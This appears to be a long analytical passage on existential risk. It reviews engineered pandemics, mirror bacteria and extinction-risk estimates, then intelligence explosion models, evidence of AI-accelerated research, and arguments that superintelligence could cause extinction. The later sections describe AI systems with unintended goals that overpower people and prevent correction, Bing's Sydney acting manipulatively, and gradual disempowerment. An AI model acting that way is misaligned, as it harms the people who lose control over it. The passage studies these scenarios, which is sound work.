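Past survival sets no limit on the risk from a new technology, so the figure of 1 in 870,000 a year does not apply to engineered pandemics. There is also a biological reason to treat them separately from natural ones. Natural selection favours strains that spread. It does not favour killing every host, and a strain that kills quickly often has less time to infect someone else. This trade-off makes it unlikely that a natural pathogen will be both as lethal and as transmissible as possible. It does not guarantee that a host species will survive, since evolution has no foresight, and the chytrid fungus has eliminated many species of frog.

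Someone designing a biological weapon could give a pathogen a combination of traits that natural selection would not favour. An accident could also release a pathogen that researchers had altered for a legitimate purpose, such as studying how diseases spread. In either case, natural selection would start to act against the combination only after the release. Milder strains might then spread further than the original, but this could take longer than the pandemic itself.

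Accidents with natural pathogens have happened. 80,000 Hours describes an influenza strain that appeared in 1977 and closely matched one from 1950, which is consistent with a faulty vaccine trial. A leak from a British laboratory caused the last known smallpox death in 1978, a year after the disease had disappeared in nature. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory killed about 60 people in a nearby town.

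At least one state had an offensive biological weapons programme in most years of the twentieth century, by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's count. The Biological Weapons Convention now bans such programmes, but when they wrote, its support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million and more than 450 posts.

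In 2023, Anjali Gopal and colleagues described two ways a pandemic could bring down civilisation. In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more diseases spread so destructively that supplies of food, water and power fail and law enforcement breaks down. In the "stealth" scenario, a disease with no early symptoms infects most of humanity before anyone recognises the danger. They thought both would most likely involve pathogens that people had modified.

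Neither scenario, as described, would cause human extinction. *No Place to Hide?*, a paper on how regions would cope with global catastrophes, warns that the loss of essential workers, followed by famine, could kill far more people than the disease. Extinction would still require everyone to die, including people who already grow their own food.

### Mirror bacteria

According to 80,000 Hours, a group of 38 scientists warned in December 2024 against creating "mirror bacteria", a type of organism that does not exist. The group included Nobel laureates and many of the people who had been working towards making them.

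Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can make one yet, although it might become possible in less than a decade.

Immune systems evolved to recognise the ordinary forms of biological molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror bacteria. The scientists feared lethal infections in humans, animals and plants. The bacteria would also have few natural predators and might spread through the environment as an invasive species. One scientist compared living in a contaminated area to having a severe immune deficiency, since contact with soil or dust could be fatal.

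If these predictions are right, mirror bacteria would avoid most of the obstacles that usually keep a disease from wiping out its host species. Like the environmental pathogens in Sun and colleagues' model, they would not die out as people became rare. People who isolated themselves would be safe only as long as they could keep out contaminated dust and feed themselves without infected crops or animals.

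The predictions are still theoretical, and nobody could fully test them without making the organism. The group concluded that researchers should avoid this line of work unless someone shows it to be safe. Avoiding it seems to sacrifice little, since the group thought the likely benefits were small and that safer methods could probably achieve them.

### Three estimates of the risk

To judge whether preventing extinction was a good use of biosecurity money, Millett and Snyder-Beattie needed to know how likely extinction was. With no past cases to count, they made three rough estimates, using a survey, an assessment of laboratory research, and the statistics of terrorism and war. They describe all three as highly uncertain and useful mainly for comparing orders of magnitude.

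| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemics | 2% by 2100 | About 1 in 4,600 |
| Survey, natural pandemics | 0.05% by 2100 | About 1 in 180,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.016–0.8% chance of a pandemic × 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| Bioterrorism | 1 attack a year × 0.000014 × 10% | About 1 in 700,000 |
| Biological warfare | 1 war every two years × 0.0001 × 10% × 10% | About 1 in 2 million |

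(The annual figures for the survey come from dividing the answers evenly over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100.)

The survey was an informal one at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, and the percentages in the table are the median answers for the chance of extinction. Participants were asked exactly the right question, but people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most, and nobody had tested how well they judged probabilities. Their answer for natural pandemics is nearly five times the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the age of the genus *Homo*, so either the participants were too pessimistic or they thought modern conditions had made disease more dangerous.

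The laboratory estimate starts from a 2015 assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which followed a controversy over bird flu experiments. Gryphon put the chance that an accident in American research of this type would start a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then quadrupled it, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe.

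That last number determines the answer, and they concede that it is somewhat arbitrary. If the true figure were one in 100, the risk would be a hundred times higher. The number also covers both permanent collapse and extinction, and its wording is ambiguous in the way Beard and colleagues pointed out.

The estimates for terrorism and war use a power law, as Hanson's did. For attacks with chemical or biological weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie took an exponent of 0.5 from earlier research. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then

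(5,000,000,000)^−0.5 ≈ 0.000014

They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that 10% of attacks on this scale would eventually cause extinction. For wars, they used an exponent of 0.41 and assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for 10% of the wars that killed over 5 billion people.

This extrapolates very far from little data. Gryphon listed 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, but the only deaths were the five caused by the anthrax letters of 2001. The power law, however, requires every attack to have at least one victim. There is also some confusion between deaths and injuries. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is one by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose nerve gas injured far more people than it killed.

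The choice of exponent matters even more. Hanson cites a value of 1.4 for terrorist attacks in general, and using it in the same formula makes the result about 500 million times smaller. The calculation therefore cannot establish the size of the risk.

The highest estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 10,000 times the lowest. All the estimates are below Ord's figure of about 1 in 30 for existential catastrophe from such pandemics over the next century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suspect that their calculations from historical data are too low, because these leave out future technology that could make advanced weapons much easier to build.

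Their conclusion about spending depends less on biology than on how much weight future people are given. They considered a $250 billion programme to bring health systems everywhere up to international standards for a century, and assumed it would reduce the risk of extinction by 1%. Under the laboratory estimate, and assuming a future population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years, each year of life saved would cost between $31 and $1,600. If benefits lose 5% of their value for each year of delay, the cost rises to between $330,000 and $16 million, and ordinary health care is better value.

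### The case against extinction by pandemic

A sceptic can accept that engineered pandemics might kill billions of people and still doubt that they could kill everyone. A disease would have to overcome several obstacles to cause extinction, and any one of them could leave enough survivors for humanity to recover.

To cause human extinction, a pandemic would first have to reach everybody. Some people live on remote islands or have almost no contact with the outside world, and others would isolate themselves once they heard the news. American Samoa closed its ports during the 1918 pandemic and had no deaths from influenza. But the 1918 virus reached almost every human community, even before passenger air travel. Some common infections eventually reach over 95% of a population, though infecting 95% of humanity would still leave 400 million people uninfected.

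The disease would also have to kill practically everyone it infected. People differ in their genes, age and previous infections, so the same pathogen rarely affects them all equally. Many older people escaped the 1918 influenza, probably because they had been exposed to a similar virus in childhood. A few diseases kill nearly every patient, such as rabies once symptoms appear, but rabies hardly ever passes between people. The epidemics in the Americas are a reason not to rely too much on differences between people, because immunity to one disease did not protect survivors from the next, although some people survived even there.

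Health services can fight a pandemic by detecting outbreaks, tracing cases, treating patients and developing vaccines. Even without a vaccine or cure, treating symptoms can greatly reduce the share of patients who die. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that better health systems would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everyone would plan for such defences. The 1% is a guess, but it seems right that medicine would help least in the worst case. Avoiding other people would still work against most diseases that spread through human contact.

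Time also favours the survivors. Milder strains may replace deadlier ones, and a disease with no reservoir eventually runs out of people to infect.

Finally, almost nobody wants humanity to end. A state that released an uncontrollable disease would endanger its own people, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any government had tried to build a weapon capable of causing extinction. They worry, however, that a government might want one as a deterrent. Among non-state groups, they name Aum Shinrikyo, which they say sought biological weapons specifically to cause extinction, and R.I.S.E., which wanted to kill most of humanity to protect nature. Neither group had the necessary skills. Aum tried and failed to turn anthrax into a weapon, and its deadly attacks used nerve gas instead. This lack of skill is the part of the sceptic's case most likely to weaken over time, as biotechnology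 becomes cheaper and AI systems may help people who lack expertise. An accident could happen without any motive, but it is less likely than a deliberate attack to involve a pathogen with every trait needed for extinction.

The combined strength of these arguments depends on whether the obstacles are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five obstacles and a disease has a 10% chance of overcoming each. If the chances are independent, the probability of overcoming all five is 1 in 100,000. But a team that can design a disease to overcome one obstacle might well be able to design it to overcome others, and the combined probability could then be much closer to 10%. The sceptic's case is strong for natural diseases, because we have little reason to expect all the obstacles to fail together. For an engineered disease, the case depends mainly on how few people will ever have both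 the ability and the wish to make one that overcomes them all.

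## How an intelligence explosion would work

Researchers can estimate how often pandemics occur from centuries of records. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the case for one depends on arguments about how research works and, more recently, on data from companies whose AI systems help build their successors.

### Good, Vinge and the word "singularity"

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He mostly welcomed the prospect, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he added the condition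 that people must be able to keep it under control.

His argument leaves out how much better each machine would be than the last and how long each one would take to build. If each improvement were smaller and harder to find than the one before, the machines would keep getting better without an explosion.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Like Good, he expected greater minds to create still greater ones, each faster than the last. He also thought nobody could use present-day ideas to predict what would happen after that point.

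People now use "singularity" in three senses:

- **Accelerating change.** Technology improves faster and faster, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues from long-run trends in computing. This could happen even if people did all the inventing.
- **An event horizon.** Prediction fails beyond some point, as Vinge argued. AI could reach that point slowly.
- **An intelligence explosion.** AI systems improve AI research, as in Good's argument.

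The first two senses are in tension, since anyone who extends a smooth curve several decades ahead is claiming to know roughly what will happen. Many authors still use the terms interchangeably. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, use both "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" to mean a fairly rapid transition from human-level AI to systems far more capable than all of humanity.

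### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's idea into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an ordinary person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
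3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing gets in the way.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He also points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that engineers could produce it too. AI companies have since used a different method, training systems on enormous amounts of data, but their progress makes the premise easier to accept than it was in 2010.

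The second premise depends on how people create AI. Having a child produces a human-level intelligence, but parents cannot adjust the process to produce a superhuman one. Chalmers expects the methods used to create AI to be extendible. Prinz (2013), in a commentary on the article, gives the examples of running a simulated brain faster than a real one and simulating evolution for longer.

The third premise contains Good's loop. AI+ is better than people at designing AI, so it can design something better than itself, which can do the same again. This leads to AI++ only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first system improves on its designers by 10%, the second improves on the first by 5%, the third improves on the second by 2.5%, and so on. Each system is better than the last, but the improvements level off at about 21% above the original designers. Chalmers assumes instead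 that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained after a talk by Chalmers that he had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The comparison with a mouse only partly answers this, because there is no agreed scale for comparing mice, people and machines. But his argument can work without one if a single ability, such as designing AI systems, can keep increasing itself, and if other important abilities increase along with it.

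In *The singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012) restated his conclusion as the claim that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless a defeater prevents this. Possible defeaters include a ceiling on intelligence, a shortage of resources, a disaster and a decision not to build the next system. His claim is much weaker than a prediction that AI will far surpass humanity within a few months.

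### The feedback model

Suppose AI systems do all AI research, using a fixed number of chips. Their software capability doubles when the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. Let r be the number of times capability doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles.

If r is 1 and researchers have done 100 units of work so far, the next doubling of capability takes another 100 units. The doubling after that takes 200, because the total has to rise from 200 to 400. But the AI workforce is now twice as productive, so it finishes those 200 units in the same time as the previous 100, and capability keeps doubling at a steady pace.

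If r is 0.7, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or 2.7, for each doubling of capability. The first doubling takes about 169 units of work and the second about 455. A workforce that is twice as productive needs 1.35 times as long for the second as it did for the first. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The first part of the exponent, 1/r, reflects how much harder the research becomes, and the −1 reflects the doubled workforce. Below r = 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the AI systems become better at finding them, and progress slows down. Above r = 1, the AI systems improve faster than the research gets harder, and progress speeds up.

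The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as capable.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 8 days | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1 | The same time | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 7 years | 27 years |

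If r is 2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about 20 months. Some economists use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this result, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Real software cannot become infinitely capable, so r would eventually have to fall as the best algorithms approached whatever limits exist.

### Chips, experiments and bottlenecks

The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. They may not, because AI research requires many experiments, which need chips. By one estimate, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments and similar work.

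Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers, with the same chips, makes research only 1.41 times as fast. The formula becomes 2^(1/r − 0.5), and the dividing line moves from r = 1 to r = 2. With r at 1.2, each doubling would then take 1.26 times as long as the last, instead of slightly less time. However, better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, which partly offsets the shortage of chips. Economists have tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments, with inconclusive results.

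The time needed to train a model is a separate constraint. If a training run takes three months, adding researchers does not by itself shorten it to eight days. They would have to make the run more efficient or find improvements that do not require a new run.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how progress might come in "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing that process needs, training would be only twice as efficient. Some improvements are also tightly limited. A program that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can become at most twice as fast, while other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands.

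Many algorithmic advances might also require more computing power to be useful. In that case, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might discover excellent methods that nobody could yet use.

The supply of chips can grow, though. More capable AI earns more money, which can pay for more chips, and those chips can produce more capable AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic loop to the technological one. Growth becomes explosive when the two together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This result assumes that automation spreads fast enough to overcome the bottlenecks, but power stations and chip factories take years to build.

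### Forethought's estimates

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 58% chance that it is above 1, which makes acceleration slightly more likely than not.

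They also estimate that software would improve 2 to 32 times faster on the day AI systems took over the research, with a central value of 8. This initial jump could be very disruptive even if r is too low for the loop to sustain itself. Suppose that software used to double in capability once a year, automation makes it improve eight times faster, and r is 0.7. The first doubling takes about six weeks. Each later one takes longer, and by the eighth the pace is back to one doubling a year. But when the eighth begins, capability has already risen 128-fold in about two and a half years, which would previously have taken seven.

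Davidson and Houlden combine these ranges with guesses about the ultimate limits of software. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Both estimates assume that AI has already automated the research.

The value of r is uncertain because researchers estimate it from past growth in algorithmic efficiency and research effort, and companies publish little about either. The estimates also come from a period when the number of chips was growing rapidly, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress would have happened without the additional chips.

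### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such growth assumptions lack support. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, which he considers extraordinary and in need of correspondingly strong evidence.

His main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also expects physical limits on resources such as energy, and bottlenecks, because a process can go no faster than its slowest essential step. Finally, he argues that huge increases in computing have often produced only modest gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, have improved by roughly constant steps as their computing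 power grew exponentially.

The chip example is weaker than it looks. Although ideas became harder to find, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times while the research workforce doubled about four times. That corresponds to an r of about 5, far above the dividing line. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated. Thorstad can reply, however, that doubling the number of transistors is not the same as doubling intelligence.

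His point about performance is harder to answer because it depends on how one measures intelligence. Each fixed gain in chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, so the same progress looks slow when measured by rating and fast when measured by odds. The feedback loop depends on how much extra research a more capable system can do, which can't be determined from chess.

Thorstad's objections weaken claims of an unlimited explosion more than they weaken Chalmers's prediction about the coming centuries. They are also compatible with a large but temporary burst of progress. He is right that neither Good nor Chalmers showed that the gains would keep pace with the difficulty.

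### Is the loop strong enough?

"Recursive self-improvement" has become the usual name for the loop, but its meaning varies. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two researchers report that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to fully autonomous improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote, instead examines whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of chips and human researchers stopped growing.

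Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. They put the return to research, which corresponds to r, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They also estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For the loop to sustain itself, that 4.5-point gain must roughly double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point.

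They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is equivalent to a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research productivity by only about half.

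Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The METR note says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

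The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger gap than the one between 9% and 15%. The productivity figure could account for a difference this large. If AI had made Anthropic's staff only 1.5 times as productive, the gain would be about 2.5% per point, a sixth of the 15% the loop needs.

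According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argued in September 2026 that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process and that progress showed no sign of speeding up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but point out that each gain has cost more than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, expects AI systems to become good at AI research as suddenly as they did at mathematics, where they went from failing at simple sums to solving major open problems within about three years.

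*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, argues that governments should prepare without waiting for this dispute to end. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to an Israeli news report, Srugim's *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים* ("Millions of digital researchers"), they warn that one organisation might command the equivalent of millions of leading human researchers. They want companies to report how far they have automated their research, with independent auditors inside the companies and limits on how much AI systems may improve in a given period. They want to act early because an explosion might leave no time to act once it had begun.

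Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The sample was small, and experts could agree with that statement while thinking an intelligence explosion unlikely.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led it. At the time, the company had found no sustained doubling in its overall rate of progress. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report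 published with the model.

METR gave a larger estimate on 5 November. After spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, it concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7, but METR also counted models that Anthropic had not released. An analysis limited to public models, as Naam's had to be, could miss much of the acceleration.

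METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mostly by assisting human researchers. On that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic removed most of the material METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

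Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for the missing data. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate from a few months earlier (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even a programmer who works 12 times as fast may spend most of the day waiting for experiments, so research could speed up by much less.

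Output is a little more informative. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in 2026 as in 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that if researchers had previously spent half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code would make them about 2.8 times as productive, the square root of eight. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when AI can easily write long programs.

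AI progress has also accelerated before for other reasons. Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. In April 2026, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in its Claude Mythos Preview model to human research, not to help from AI.

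Even if METR is right about the cause, a doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself. Suppose the loop has half the necessary strength, so that each step of progress leads to another half-step, then a quarter-step, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. Progress would eventually be twice as fast as without the loop and stay at that pace as long as the supply of chips and researchers kept growing at its usual rate. A loop with more than the necessary strength would also double the pace, but the pace would then keep rising. METR saw no major bottleneck that would halt further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.

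Its report still surprised many forecasters. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superintelligence that fully automates AI research in 2027 not far below 50%. He also warned that some people were overreacting and treating 2027 as the expected date.

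### From better AI research to superintelligence

Chalmers's argument requires other abilities to improve along with the ability to design AI. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an open question, separating the "narrow" capabilities that speed up AI research from the "broad" ones that matter elsewhere. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities in the near term. An AI system can practise millions of times on programs and mathematical proofs because they are easy to check, while political strategies and business plans take much longer to test.

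In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) likewise disputes the assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. A company might have systems that improve their test scores very quickly but remain mediocre at much of what people do. Progress might, however, spread from narrow abilities to broad ones. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a system trying only to raise its scores discovers how to learn a new skill from very few examples. Its successors could then become good at tasks that nobody had trained them to do.

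## How superhuman AI could cause human extinction

Rapid progress in AI would not kill anyone by itself. An intelligence explosion might produce systems that do what people ask of them and cure one disease after another. An argument that leads from superintelligence to human extinction needs three more premises:

1. The systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
2. They are capable enough to prevail when people try to stop them.
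3. People cannot survive the outcome that the systems bring about.

A system has a goal, in this sense, if it steers events towards some outcome and finds another route when something blocks its first one, whether or not it feels anything.

Any of these premises could be true without the others. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative personality called Sydney (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). Microsoft had not planned this, but Sydney did little harm because it could do little except talk. If the first two premises held and the third did not, AI systems would take power from people but leave them alive. This loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests, could be permanent without causing extinction.

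### The case that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, defend all three premises in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill every human, whoever built it and whatever they wanted it to do.

Their argument for the first premise starts from how developers make AI systems. Instead of writing down a system's goals, developers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training. They cannot yet read its goals from those numbers, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour later.

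Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it produced people who enjoy sugar and sex because both used to help them survive and reproduce. Once people had the technology, they invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Someone who knew only what natural selection favoured would have struggled to predict either invention. They argue that a superintelligence's goals would be just as hard to predict from its training.

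Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second premise with chess. A beginner who plays a top chess program cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. They therefore do not claim to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. They also expect people to have only one attempt at making it safe. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a system that can stop people from correcting it is like a space probe after launch, which nobody can reach to repair.

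The chess comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because both players start with the same pieces, whereas people would start with all the factories, power stations and armies. A beginner with a large enough head start can beat a champion, and we cannot infer from chess how much intelligence an AI would need to overcome people's advantage.

The comparison with evolution has a different weakness. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that today's leading systems learn from human writing and behave much more like people than early theorists such as Yudkowsky expected. Developers can also test a system and retrain it when they dislike the results, which natural selection cannot do because it has no foresight. This is evidence against very alien goals in current systems. It is weaker evidence about later systems, which might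 learn mainly by practising tasks. It is also limited because a system can predict what a kind person would write without being kind.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks people are mistaken to reject the whole argument because they find a rogue AI implausible. In his view, the underlying danger is the power that superintelligence would give its users, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. A human could supply the harmful goal, so the first premise is not strictly necessary. He adds that work on making AI do what its users want may even bring the dangerous capabilities closer.

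### Indifference instead of malice

The third premise might hold even if the machine is indifferent to people rather than hostile. In an AI Frontiers example much like Bostrom's calculating device, a system that counts paperclips can never rule out an error in its total, so it turns the whole solar system into equipment for checking the count. Without malfunctioning or being hostile to people, it uses the material they need to live.

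Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the waste heat alone could be fatal. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines on Earth released as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, which would take about 6,000 times as much power as people use now, the surface would have to warm by roughly 50°C to radiate the extra heat into space. Energy use would reach that level in about 440 years if it grew by 2% a year, but in less than 13 years if it doubled every year.

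An indifferent system might also treat people as a threat, since they could switch it off or build a rival. This would give it a reason to disarm humanity, though not necessarily to kill everyone.

One objection is that a superintelligence that could use the rest of the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to people, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that places no value on people would have no reason to accept even a small loss. This part of the dispute depends on whether training would leave a superintelligence with a little concern for people or none. A little concern might be enough to keep humanity alive, but not necessarily free or in conditions that anyone would choose.

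### Gradual disempowerment

Extinction might not require a takeover. In a response to the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey published as *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of Kulveit's co-authors cites Yudkowsky and Soares for the fast route to extinction and *Gradual Disempowerment* for the slow one.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people. A state that let its population starve would run out of workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

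AI could remove the influence people have over the economy through their work and spending. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If machines do most work better and more cheaply than people, wages shrink, and people have less to spend unless governments redistribute the profits. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that do not. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from earlier economic research, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks but collapse before it has taken over every task, so early wage growth would not guarantee high wages later.

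A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would resemble an oil state, which can pay its army and reward its elite without asking much of its citizens. If machines also replaced soldiers and police officers, nobody would be left to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Culture has had a similar safeguard, since an ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it. Machines could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers.

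Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy, would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The unintended goal would then be that of the economy or the state as a whole, not of any one machine.

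Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but no longer have much influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. Machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and businesses stop maintaining the supply chains that people need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes how people could become unable to afford to survive. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, expects pollution, exhausted resources or war to kill everyone once automated industries can keep an economy going without people.

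*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose power. Billions of people who were losing their incomes might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between companies and between countries would make interrupting it difficult, but do not show it would be impossible.

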